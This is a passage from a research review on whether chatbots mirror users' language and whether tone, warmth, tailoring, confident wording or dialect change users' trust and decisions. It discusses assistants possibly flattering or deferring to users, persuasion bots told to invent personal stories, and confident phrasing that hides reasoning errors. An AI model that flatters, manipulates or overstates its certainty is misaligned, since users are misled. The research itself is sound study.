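The length of ChatGPT's messages also makes it hard to compare the two sides. Judging by the sample sizes, a user's message and its reply together average about 430 words and punctuation marks in the English WildChat data, compared with about 40 for two messages in Ubuntu and 28 in DailyDialog. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee show that their score equals the covariance between message and reply (how strongly the feature tends to appear in both or neither) divided by how often the partner uses the feature. Suppose the covariance is 0.03 in both directions, and a class of words appears in 90% of ChatGPT's replies but only 45% of users' messages. ChatGPT would score 0.03/0.45, or 0.067, and users would score 0.03/0.90, or 0.033.

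These rates are invented, but they almost reproduce the observed gap with a link that is equally strong in both directions. The same could happen with nouns, since a long reply often has more room than a one-line follow-up to repeat the other side's words. Blevins does not report how often each side used each feature, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from length.

### Evidence from other models

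The WildChat logs in this study come only from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now very old. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) examined a newer model, GPT-4o, in 1,319 English conversations from a later release of WildChat, using a measure less sensitive to length. They calculated the share of each message's words that belonged to each of ten classes, including "I" words, "you" words and hedges, and scored how similar these shares were in neighbouring messages. They then subtracted the similarity between each message and a randomly chosen message from another conversation.

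GPT-4o's replies were .068 more similar to the message they answered than to a random user's message. Users' messages were .037 more similar to the reply they followed than to a random reply. The two studies use different scales, so it is a coincidence that these figures are almost identical to Blevins's for function words. The model still followed its users more closely than they followed it. A shared topic alone should have raised the similarity about equally in both directions, although an answer may stick to a question more closely than a follow-up sticks to an answer.

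Most of GPT-4o's adjustment happened immediately. The gap was .171 for its first reply, then settled at about .068. Users adjusted more slowly. Their similarity to the model grew by about .004 per turn, entirely through "I" and "you" words. GPT-4o uses "I" relatively rarely, and its users gradually used it less too. People also said "I" less over the course of the recorded telephone calls that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, so some of this decline may be normal as a conversation goes on. The trend was also weak, since similarity rose in only 50.2% of the conversations.

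This need not conflict with the flat trends in Blevins's study. Blevins measured how strongly each message responded to the one before, and a steady response can still make two people more alike over time. Chen and colleagues also checked 499 conversations with GPT-3.5 and found a similar user-side gap of .034, which suggests users' behaviour did not change much between those models.

The telephone calls are a poor baseline for overall mirroring. Callers were less similar to their own partner than to a random one, by .031, perhaps because one person was telling a story while the other gave replies like "yeah". The callers' turns averaged 18 words, compared with 324 for messages written to GPT-4o. A fair comparison would need long written exchanges between people.

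Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared models' replies with the original human replies in the same conversations. They removed one speaker's later turns from conversations in DailyDialog, film scripts and radio interviews, and had 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families fill the gaps. In 44 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model's replies matched the previous speaker's function words better than a random utterance did. In 79% of the combinations, they also reused more of the previous speaker's words than the original human replies did.

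Half of these models had only learned to predict text, and the other half had further training to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned models generally mirrored less, although they repeated names more often. This weighs against the idea that models mirror users because developers trained them to please. Blevins and colleagues suggest that mirroring comes from the first stage of training, in which models learn from documents that mostly keep to one style.

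Some of the apparent mirroring was also an accident of the scoring. The largest Llama model without instruction training seemed to match people's quantifiers unusually well, but it hardly used any, whether or not the other speaker had just used one. In one dialogue, a customer buying flowers said "I will take ten." The human reply offered "some baby's breath" to go with them, while the model asked "Do you want them delivered?" The model's shorter, plainer question scored as a better match because it left out "some".

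The models, like the people, matched the earlier turns of the speaker they were playing more than those of the other speaker. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) found a similar pattern in people who wrote stories with four language models, one of them Claude. What people wrote was slightly closer in meaning to their own previous turn than to the model's. A partner's style does affect how people write, but their own habits seem to affect it more.

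None of the logs in these studies come from a version of ChatGPT released after November 2024. The Gemma and Llama results are little help in extrapolating to current assistants, because larger models mirrored only slightly less than smaller ones and the difference was not significant. Current assistants may well mirror more or less than GPT-4o did.

### Whether mirroring amounts to influence

The experiment on 16 models had them complete existing dialogues, with no live user to influence, so a high convergence score is not enough to show that a model flatters or manipulates its users. *Characterizing the spiral* cites the experiment as evidence that models adapt to the people they talk to, and considers mirroring as one possible mechanism in delusions associated with AI, but the experiment did not test whether mirroring changes users' minds.

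The first problem is that a reply often has to repeat a noun to stay on topic. When the coffee-cart owner asks about wages, a useful answer has to mention wages. ChatGPT's high noun score may therefore reflect little more than the fact that it answered the question. Blevins tried to reduce this problem by choosing nouns with synonyms, but the English list includes "code", "file", "function" and "customer". If a programmer asks about a function, a reply that calls it something else would confuse them.

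To check for topic effects, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee compared each line of film dialogue with an earlier line by the other character, skipping the one immediately before it. The topic would usually be the same, but convergence fell every time, sometimes sharply. It also fell when they shuffled each character's lines within a conversation. This suggests that film characters echo the line they are answering more than the shared topic would explain. Blevins reports no such check for ChatGPT.

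Negation is even harder to interpret. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues left it out of their later study of power because it seems to carry meaning. Suppose the owner writes "I don't see a mistake in my figures." The assistant could reply "No, there isn't one" or "The costs don't come to $4,100." Both replies contain a negation, so both count as convergence, but the first accepts the owner's view and the second rejects it. Anyone looking for sycophancy needs to tell these replies apart and can't do so from the score.

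Negation also has a large effect on the averages. Without it, ChatGPT's score for English function words falls from .068 to .050 and its users' score falls from .035 to .029, while the score for people in DailyDialog rises from .036 to .041. ChatGPT's lead over people in everyday dialogue therefore shrinks from .032 to .009, and it scores lower than they do on articles, prepositions, conjunctions and quantifiers. It still scores more than twice as high as people in the Ubuntu chats. The claim that ChatGPT mirrors far more than people do is thus much stronger for nouns and negation, where meaning and topic interfere most, than for the words that best represent style.

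One could also infer that the side that mirrors more is deferring to the side with more power. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found this pattern in about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 in the US Supreme Court. Lawyers echoed the justices more than the justices echoed them. They also echoed justices who later voted against them more than those who voted for them. Wikipedia editors echoed others less after being promoted to administrator. If the same reasoning applied to ChatGPT, its higher mirroring scores would suggest that it defers to the user as the side with more power.

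But the pattern may not reflect power even among people. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, reanalysed the same two collections. They confirmed that speakers in general aligned more with powerful partners on some classes of words, but the effect of power vanished or reversed when they accounted for the length of the previous message. Message lengths differ greatly between users and assistants, so this result is a good reason not to treat mirroring in chat logs as deference.

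Finally, logs rarely show whether anyone was persuaded. WildChat records what people typed, but not what they believed beforehand or did afterwards. It also contains few requests for advice, where influence would matter most. When Chen and colleagues sorted their 1,319 GPT-4o conversations by keyword, only 22 counted as requests for advice, and they found no significant convergence by users in those. Testing whether mirroring raises trust requires experiments that deliberately vary mirroring, which a later section covers.

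The closest evidence in logs comes from arguments between people. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *Winning Arguments* (2016) paired 3,456 arguments that earned a delta with similar ones that did not. The successful arguments shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the original post but a larger proportion of common words such as "the" and "of". On its own, this would suggest that matching someone's style helps persuade them while repeating their subject matter does not.

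The result for common words did not hold when the researchers cut the longer argument in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The successful arguments were then less similar to the original post on every measure. A later study of the same forum, *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023), however, found that successful arguments overlapped slightly more with the original post in words overall, with an average score of 0.132 compared with 0.129. The difference is tiny compared with the variation between arguments. Neither study can show whether shared words changed anyone's mind, since people who write good arguments may also read the original post more carefully.

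## Experiments on tone with the content held fixed

An experimenter can separate the effect of wording from the effect of arguments by randomly assigning readers to different wordings of the same message. Psychologists were already doing this with courtroom testimony in the 1970s.

### Powerful and powerless speech

In the summer of 1974, researchers taped every criminal trial in the Superior Court of Durham County, North Carolina, producing more than 150 hours of recordings. *Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978) used them to identify the styles of testimony that witnesses often adopted.

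The style that attracted most attention was "powerless" speech. A powerless speaker hedges ("sort of", "kind of"), hesitates ("uh", "um") and adds tag questions such as "isn't it?", while a powerful speaker mostly avoids all three. In 1978, Erickson, Lind and two colleagues found that people judged powerful speakers more credible and attractive, according to Hosman, Huebner and Siltanen's *The Impact of Power-of-Speech Style, Argument Strength, and Need for Cognition* (2002). In a simulated trial in *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987), participants rated speakers with few hedges and hesitations highest for authority and attractiveness, and the wording also affected how guilty the defendant seemed.

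It is less clear that powerful speech persuades people. Hosman and colleagues review four earlier studies, of which one found no effect on attitudes and three found some. In one of the three, the powerful style increased persuasion more in an audio recording than in a written message, which suggests the effect may be weaker in text chat. In another, *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* (1998), hesitations made a message less persuasive only when the speaker was highly expert.

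Hosman and colleagues then had 115 students read a speech in favour of a $100 increase in university parking fees, with either strong or weak arguments. For the powerless version, they added 15 or 16 hedges, hesitations and tag questions to a speech of about 320 words. The style had a small direct effect on the students' attitudes, and some indirect effects through the thoughts it prompted. The results did not support the researchers' prediction, based on the elaboration likelihood model, that the style's influence would depend on the strength of the arguments and on how much each student enjoyed thinking.

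### The flood-budget experiment

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a similar test with an AI assistant. The final sample of 407 people in the United Kingdom read about Harborview, a fictional city that faced worsening floods and was considering a new barrier system. Experts had assessed the system's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. Then they chatted with an assistant built on GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

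The assistant used the same pre-written points with every participant to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Each answer followed a template of one sentence, three bullet points and a closing line that encouraged the participant to re-evaluate the budget. The assistant had instructions not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. There was no right answer, because the researchers had invented the case and both sides offered only opinions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the assistant led anyone to a worse decision.

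The experiment varied warmth and tailoring independently, giving four versions of the assistant, each with 100 to 103 participants. The two warm versions opened with one of three greetings that praised the question, such as "Great question", and put emojis after the greeting, the one-sentence answer and the last bullet point. The two tailored versions fitted their answers to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. They said they would explain things based on the participant's background, then used suitable analogies and terms, so a nurse might have read about triage.

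The researchers measured persuasion as the drop in each person's confidence in the experts, so someone who went from 70 to 60 scored 10. They measured reliance by the person's second decision on the budget, taking the first into account.

| Assistant | Average drop in confidence in the experts (95% interval) | Switched to rejection, among those who first approved | Warmth rating (1–7) | Words per answer |
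|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 (6.7 to 16.3) | 60% | 4.2 | 98 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 (−0.2 to 9.0) | 54% | 4.7 | 119 |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 (−0.6 to 8.6) | 58% | 5.4 | 98 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 (3.5 to 12.9) | 56% | 5.5 | 119 |

The plain assistant, which was neither warm nor tailored, persuaded people most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it 7 to 8 points less persuasive, depending on the statistical model. With both, it was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain version after adjustment for participants' traits, a gap that could easily be chance. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth had no significant effect. The experiment therefore shows only that warmth made the assistant less persuasive when its answers weren't tailored, not that warmth does so in general.

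Even that result needs to be replicated. The plausible range for the loss from warmth alone is about 1 to 14 points. The researchers calculated that a sample of this size could reliably detect only effects somewhat larger than the ones they found, and statistically significant results from slightly undersized samples tend to exaggerate the true effect.

The decisions barely depended on the version. Of the 291 people who had approved the budget, 166 (57%) now rejected it, while only 11 of the 116 who had rejected it switched to approving it. Nobody reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so some people might have switched anyway, and the closing line in every answer nudged them. But the lopsided pattern suggests that the arguments caused much of the change.

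Most approvers changed their decision, although average confidence in the experts fell by only 7 points. The two questions measured different things, and a participant could still think the experts competent but decide that the city had better uses for the money. A small shift in opinion can also change a yes-or-no answer, but only for people who were close to undecided.

### Why the plain assistant may have won

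Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and praise may have looked like salesmanship. The analogies may have diluted the arguments, because a remark about someone's hobby gives them no information about flood barriers. None of these explains why the two features worked better together. The researchers suggest this happened because personal references fit a warm style but seem out of place in a neutral one.

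Tailoring added 21 words to the average answer, and both warmth and tailoring made the text easier to read according to the Flesch formula, which favours short words and sentences. The researchers therefore added length and readability to their statistical model as covariates, to separate their influence from that of warmth and tailoring. The interaction between warmth and tailoring remained significant, but with readability in the model, neither feature had a significant effect on its own.

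Adjusting for readability doesn't show that it was the real cause. Adjustment works best for differences that exist before the experiment starts, such as age, but here the researchers' own changes altered the readability. Their calculation counted each line as a sentence, so a greeting like "Great question" raised the score by itself, and the score partly measured warmth, which it was supposed to be separate from. There were also hardly any equally readable warm and neutral answers to compare. Untailored neutral answers averaged 26 on the Flesch scale and untailored warm ones 34, with a spread of about 3 points within each group.

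The covariates can't rule out readability as an explanation either. Length alone is unlikely to explain the interaction, since tailoring added the same number of words in both tones but reduced persuasion only in the neutral one. Settling the question would take another experiment, with warm and neutral answers written to the same length and reading level from the start.

### Studies in which warmth seemed to help

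Kadambi and colleagues found more favorable results for friendly chatbots. Their 115 participants each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships, and rated it after every second exchange. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence across three levels each for 58 participants, and varied two kinds of empathy for the other 57.

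Compared with minimal warmth, medium warmth raised trust by 0.54 points and maximal warmth by only slightly more, 0.6 points. Ratings of how human the chatbot seemed followed much the same pattern. In the empathy group, trust rose by about 0.5 points when the chatbot showed that it understood the user's state of mind, but did not rise when it seemed to share the user's feelings. Personal topics made the chatbot seem more human than factual ones did (4.1 against 3.3 in the warmth group), but no more trustworthy.

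These results are about impressions, since nobody had to make a decision. Each participant also met every combination of warmth and competence in turn, which may have made the contrasts more striking than they would be for someone who uses a single assistant. Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal also raised its warmth rating by 0.9 points, so participants did not judge the two qualities independently.

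Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, gave 470 people in the United States a task with a right answer. Participants imagined arriving in an unfamiliar capital without a phone or documents, then had to find their country's embassy on a map. A friendly version of a chatbot called NAVI guided 155 of them, a direct version guided 157, and the remaining 158 clicked through written instructions with no chatbot. Both chatbot versions ran on GPT-4.1 and revealed the same route step by step.

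Users of the friendly version were more satisfied, scoring 101.9 against 95.9 on a scale from 19 to 133, a small to moderate effect of 0.36 standard deviations. They were also more likely to find the embassy (76% against 62%), though the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 24 percentage points. But they did not rate the friendly version as significantly more helpful, and the people with written instructions did best.

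Tone may not have caused the difference in success. The friendly NAVI also repeated directions when someone seemed confused, and occasionally commented on nearby landmarks. People are more likely to follow a direction they hear twice, whatever the guide's tone. Derner and colleagues count this behaviour as part of a friendly style, which is reasonable for a designer who wants to know whether the style as a whole works. To isolate tone, both versions would have to repeat directions equally often.

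### Eight personalities and a donation

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of styles on 360 people in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Each person chatted for three minutes with a GPT-4o bot that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The researchers gave the bot one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational reasoning. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

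Donations did not differ significantly among the eight personalities (p = .07, just above the usual cut-off of .05), and the effect was small (epsilon-squared = 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1). Pessimistic bots collected slightly more than optimistic ones, but this result was borderline and the effect even smaller (0.01). Yet people rated the pessimistic bots 0.22 points less trustworthy and 0.37 points less competent. Rational bots scored 0.36 points higher on competence than emotional ones but did not raise significantly more money.

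Participants who rated a bot one point higher on trust donated about €0.97 more. But generous people may be more trusting, so raising or lowering trust in a bot would not necessarily change donations by that amount.

The personalities also differed in content. The researchers told pessimistic bots to focus on loss and death and never mention hope, and optimistic ones to focus on success stories. Rational bots cited statistics, and emotional ones told personal stories that they had been instructed to make up. If pessimism did raise donations, it may have done so by making the animals seem to be in greater danger, which would be an effect of content rather than tone.

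The results on authority are even harder to interpret. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% recognised the bot's attitude and 74% its style of reasoning, but only 59% could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive. When a bot was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter noticed the submissiveness. The lack of an effect on donations is therefore only weak evidence that authority doesn't matter.

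### Confident wording on wrong reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how certainty words affect people's ability to spot mistakes in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture with a short moral scenario, the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail.

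The researchers then edited the wording. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", neutral versions used "likely" and "suggests", and confident versions used "definitely" and "it is evident that". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Wording | Said there was an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
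|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 41% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording led people to report significantly fewer errors than neutral wording did, while agreement and trust barely changed. A survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect. The effect matters because people who overlooked an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, almost as high as people who read sound reasoning (3.23), while those who spotted an error rated it at 1.99.

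The percentages in the table probably include answers about sound reasoning, because participants reported errors in flawed cases more often than any figure in the table. They reported an error in 39% of cases with a missing step, 69% with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, an average of 58%. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound cases. Confident wording may therefore have partly made people less willing to report errors, whether or not there were any. But Park and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for missing steps, so confident wording probably did hide some real errors.

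### When a hedge is part of the message

Whether this was an effect of style depends on what the certainty words meant to the reader. A hedge counts as substance if a reasonable reader would take it as a sign of doubt, and "might" is easily taken that way. By that standard, Park and colleagues changed the substance of the reasoning, even though they kept the verdict the same. Hosman and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who treated qualifiers as part of an argument because they express how strongly the evidence supports the claim. An "um" doesn't express this, although it may still make a speaker seem unsure.

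The older experiments also changed the content along with the tone. In the powerful version of the strong speech about parking, an expert says that higher fees went with better facilities "in virtually every case". In the powerless version, the expert says "in some cases". That is weaker evidence, so a student who found it less convincing was reasoning correctly. Some of the apparent disadvantage of powerless speech may therefore come from weaker claims.

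Researchers could check for this by showing each wording to a separate group and asking how likely the claim is to be true. If the answers differ, the versions aren't matched rewrites. The experiment could still show how people respond to expressed certainty, but researchers couldn't attribute the result to tone alone.

Users need to know whether the certainty is justified. Park and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so "definitely" didn't indicate whether the reasoning was sound. In six models' own explanations, they found words of certainty in roughly 35% to 50% and hedges in 24% to 48%. These counts don't show how often the confidence was justified.

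### Why the results disagree

One likely reason warmth did not increase trust in the flood experiment is that "neutral" assistants are already fairly warm. Participants rated the plain assistant 4.2 out of 7 for warmth, slightly above the midpoint, and the warm assistants 5.4 on average. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, going from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived warmth by 2.8 points, more than twice the difference in the flood experiment, and trust stopped rising after the medium level. The flood assistant may have started near the point where extra warmth no longer increases trust, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions. A warm baseline would not explain why warmth reduced persuasion.

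The studies also made their assistants warm in different ways. Some used stock praise and emojis, which are easy to produce, while NAVI encouraged people and helped them when they got stuck. None of these experiments varied whether the assistant matched the user's dialect or sided with the user. The next section covers dialect, and a later one covers siding with the user.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on reasoning questions in which, of all the strategies persuaders used, flattery correlated most strongly with success. This looks like the opposite of the flood result, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and persuaders may have praised people who were already starting to agree.

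The tasks also demand different things of people. Finding an embassy takes patience, and encouragement may keep a confused person going. Judging a flood budget requires weighing arguments, which emojis can only distract from. A donation depends partly on how someone feels about the cause, so a gloomy chatbot can raise money even if it is unpleasant to talk to.

What people say about an assistant is a poor guide to what they do after using it. Low stakes may be part of the reason, since the flood budget had no consequences for participants and the €10 was virtual. People may also go along with an assistant whenever they can't check it, in which case tone would have little effect. When Jones and colleagues gave participants no feedback on their answers, an assistant with a record of arguing for wrong answers still persuaded them 48% of the time. One with a perfect record did no better, at 38%.

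## Experiments on mirroring, dialect and familiarity

In the tone experiments, researchers chose one style in advance for everyone in a group, regardless of how each person spoke. Research on human conversation predicts that matching the listener's style would work better, because people like and trust a partner who behaves as they do. If so, a developer could win users' trust just by having an assistant copy them.

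### Mimicry between people and in virtual reality

Most of the experimental evidence for this prediction concerns body movements. In 1999, psychologists at New York University reported an experiment on what they called the "chameleon effect". Each of 72 students took turns describing photographs with a woman who posed as another student but worked for the researchers. She copied the posture and mannerisms of about half the students and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with the rest. The students she copied liked her more (6.6 against 5.9 on a nine-point scale) and thought the conversation went more smoothly (6.8 against 6.0).

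A person who deliberately copies someone may also smile more or make more eye contact without meaning to, but a computer-controlled character doesn't have this problem. In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) had a virtual character present an argument while it either repeated the listener's head movements after a four-second delay or replayed those of an earlier participant. People found the mimicking character more persuasive and rated it more favourably, though they did not notice the copying. *The Psychologist* reported the researchers' warning that designers could use such mimicry to manipulate people, including in online chat rooms.

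Later attempts to reproduce the effect in virtual reality have had mixed results. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) used the photograph task with virtual characters that copied people's head and torso movements after a delay of one or three seconds. In their first study, 50 people felt slightly more rapport with the mimicking character, but no more trust. The researchers had excluded 12 others who noticed the mimicry, 11 of them from the one-second group.

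They then preregistered a second study, fixing its design and analysis in advance. Forty people from European or East Asian backgrounds each met four characters, two of which mimicked them. Mimicry had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. The characters also gave advice in a virtual maze, and people did not follow it significantly more often when it came from a mimic. The sample was large enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the first study, but on some measures the data favoured "no effect" only weakly, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

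### A chatbot that copied its users' style

In text chat, an assistant can mirror only the user's words. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested this kind of mirroring in a preregistered experiment. 162 people in the United States chatted for ten minutes with Kagami, a companion chatbot based on GPT-4.1 nano.

Six groups of about 27 people each used Kagami with a different combination of three picture options and two styles. Some participants saw no picture, some chose one of several cartoon animals, and some described a character for an image model to draw. The static version of Kagami had a fixed instruction to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the adaptive version, software counted several types of function words in the user's last five messages before each reply. It turned the counts into an instruction, such as to adopt a casual and social tone, and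 added it to the system prompt. Participants did not know which version they had.

Users of the adaptive version were less satisfied, by 0.35 standard deviations, and found it less personalised, less humanlike and even less adaptive (3.7 against 4.1 out of 5, or 0.48 standard deviations). Brandt and Wang had predicted that people would prefer this version. Differences in trust and rapport were not significant.

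The evidence against the adaptive version is weaker than this list suggests. The researchers tested seven main outcomes, and a strict correction for that many tests lowers the significance cut-off from .05 to about .007. The p-value for satisfaction (.009) is just above that cut-off, and the others are higher. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that copying users pleases them.

The pictures had a separate effect. People who designed their own felt more rapport than those who picked a ready-made animal (3.96 against 3.53 out of 5). But neither group differed significantly from people who saw no picture, so designing a picture may be no better than having none.

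### An unstable persona or poor copying?

Brandt and Wang suggest that the adaptive Kagami seemed to have no consistent character. A user who gets a formal reply followed by a chatty one may struggle to form a clear impression of the assistant. They call the result an "Adaptation Paradox" because they believe the adaptive version seemed to match its users less well even though it matched them better.

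On average, though, the adaptive and static versions of Kagami had similar scores for language style matching. The static version's score fell as the conversation went on, while the adaptive version's held up better. The static version was probably mirroring users to some extent too, since the studies of chat logs found that language models tend to do this without instruction.

The researchers could have tested their explanation more directly. They asked participants whether the chatbot had kept a consistent style, but they report no results for that question.

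A follow-up gives more reason to suspect poor copying of users' style. In *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, Brandt (2025) replayed some of the users' messages to GPT-4.1 nano with instructions to match their style fully. He scored similarity on eight features, including informality, sentence length and emotional words, from −1 for opposite styles to 1 for identical ones. GPT-4.1 nano's replies scored about 0, and Claude Sonnet 4's scored only 0.04. A short instruction about tone seems to be a crude way to control so many features at once.

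The persona may also have been unstable. In the original experiment, the similarity between one adaptive reply and the next averaged only 0.20. But Brandt gives no comparable figure for the replies that the static Kagami actually wrote, and these must also have varied, since a joke and a piece of advice rarely have the same style. Poor copying is therefore the somewhat better supported explanation, though both could be right. The experiment is decent evidence against this system but weak evidence against mirroring in general. A better test would use a chatbot that copies well and compare sudden changes of style with gradual ones.

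### Matching the user and keeping a persona

Brandt's main simulation explores that choice, although no users rated the results. It describes each message as a vector, a list of eight numbers with one for each feature. It then measures synchrony, which is how similar the bot's style is to that of the user's latest message, and stability, which is how similar it is to that of the bot's own previous message.

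A bot that copies the user completely has perfect synchrony, but its style jumps whenever the user's does. One way to smooth the jumps is to average the two styles:

bₜ = (1 − α)bₜ₋₁ + αuₜ

Here bₜ is the bot's new style, bₜ₋₁ is its previous style, uₜ is the user's current style, and α controls how quickly the bot adapts. Brandt also capped the size of each change.

Suppose the bot's informality score is 0 and the user suddenly writes "lol ok nvm", which scores 2. Full copying raises the bot's score to 2, averaging with α at 0.5 raises it to 1, and a cap of 0.25 per turn raises it to 0.25. If the user stays at 2, the capped bot reaches 1.5 after six turns.

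Brandt compared full copying with this combination of averaging and a cap, using the Kagami chats and three public dialogue collections. Full copying has a synchrony of 1 by definition.

| Conversations | Stability with full copying | Stability with averaging and cap | Synchrony with averaging and cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagami chats | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Everyday conversations (DailyDialog) | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
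| People playing assigned characters (Persona-Chat) | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Conversations about emotional situations (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The bot became much steadier in every collection, but synchrony fell by 10% to 45%. In the Kagami chats, the share of turns on which the bot switched between formal, neutral and informal language fell from 25% to 9%.

These figures assume that the bot can produce any style exactly. When real models wrote the replies in 25 replayed conversations, stability rose by only 0.13 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.16 for Claude Sonnet 4. Synchrony fell by 0.08 for both, from slightly above zero to slightly below it, so the designer gave up little matching with these models.

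A bot can also have a steady style without keeping a recognisable persona. The capped bot in the example still drifts slowly towards the user, so a user who is always casual ends up with a casual bot. Brandt measured how closely the bot resembled its original assistant style. In DailyDialog, the similarity was about 0 with or without smoothing, and in Persona-Chat, smoothing lowered it from −0.07 to −0.35. Even limiting how far the bot could move from its starting style made almost no difference.

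The persona scores for the Kagami chats are hard to trust. Brandt rescaled the eight features so that the static bot averaged zero on each, then used that average as the persona. But his similarity measure compares the directions of two vectors, and a vector of zeros has no direction.

### Assistants that speak the user's dialect

An assistant can also copy a user's sociolect, a variety of language associated with a social group. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who knew Queer slang. Each person used one assistant that wrote in standard American English and one that wrote in their group's variety.

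Participants watched two short videos full of easily missed details, then answered ten questions about each, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. For each question, the assistant gave only the beginning of its answer, such as "Of course, I think it's..." in standard English or "Fa sho, I feel like it's..." in African American English. Participants then chose whether to use the assistant's answer without seeing it or work out their own. The researchers told them they would gain points for accepting a correct answer and lose points for accepting a wrong one, but never calculated any scores.

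Reliance was the share of questions on which people accepted the assistant's answer. The main analysis covered the 399 speakers of African American English and 406 users of Queer slang who correctly identified the language variety each of the two assistants used.

| Result | African American English speakers | Queer slang users |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the standard English assistant | 72.0% | 71.2% |
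| Reliance on the assistant using their own variety | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Preferred the standard English assistant | 70% | 50% |
| Trusted more | Standard English | No clear difference |
| Found more frustrating | Their own variety | Their own variety |
| Felt more like a social presence | No clear difference | Their own variety |

Both groups relied slightly more on the assistant that used standard English, but the difference was significant only for speakers of African American English (p = .03, against .09 for users of Queer slang), and even for them it was about one question in 28. The two groups differed much more in which assistant they liked.

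Basoah and colleagues suggest that people expect an AI to use standard English, especially for factual questions, and that many see an AI using a minority's language as appropriation. They add that people often grow up speaking African American English with their families, whereas most users of Queer slang learn it later. This might explain why only speakers of African American English clearly preferred the standard English assistant. Participants' comments partly fit these explanations. One said that the assistant's African American English "sounds like a joke and not natural". A user of Queer slang wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" But the researchers judged that 5.3% of comments from users of Queer slang called the assistant using their variety disrespectful, compared with 1.4% of comments from speakers of African American English.

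The phrases may be part of the problem. GPT-4 wrote them, and for Queer slang the researchers told it to imitate RuPaul and other drag performers, which probably explains why some people found the result exaggerated. The researchers screened the phrases only by checking that raters agreed on which group they associated with each one, so a phrase could pass even if it sounded like a caricature.

Some translations into African American English also changed the stated certainty. "I'm fairly certain it's" became "kinda certain it's", which readers could take as more doubtful. The Queer slang versions changed only the greeting, as in "Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's". Differences in certainty, as well as dialect, may therefore have contributed to the one significant gap in reliance.

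Participants answered by clicking buttons, so the assistants had none of their writing to mirror. Instead, the assistants addressed them in a language variety the researchers had chosen for their group. In accommodation theory, this is closer to a nurse using a sing-song voice with every old person than to mirroring. An assistant that picked up a dialect from the user's own messages might be better received, but this experiment didn't test that.

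### Three kinds of familiarity

People might call an assistant "familiar" because it addresses them informally, shares their dialect, or knows things about them. An assistant can do any one of these without the others. For example, it could write "hey, quick question about your cart" in standard English to a stranger, or remember a user's allergies and discuss them formally.

There is little direct evidence on informal address. Kagami's instructions mixed formality with friendliness and changed from turn to turn, so they did not isolate the effect of informality. Brandt cites research on tourist-information chatbots that links perceived credibility to how well the register suits the situation. If that is right, informality should help in some settings and hurt in others. Comments in the sociolect experiment also suggest this, since many people praised the standard English assistant for sounding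 professional.

The sociolect experiment on shared dialect measured people's behaviour as well as their opinions. Queer slang made the assistant feel more like a social presence but did not make people rely on it more, so a sense of closeness does not necessarily lead to reliance.

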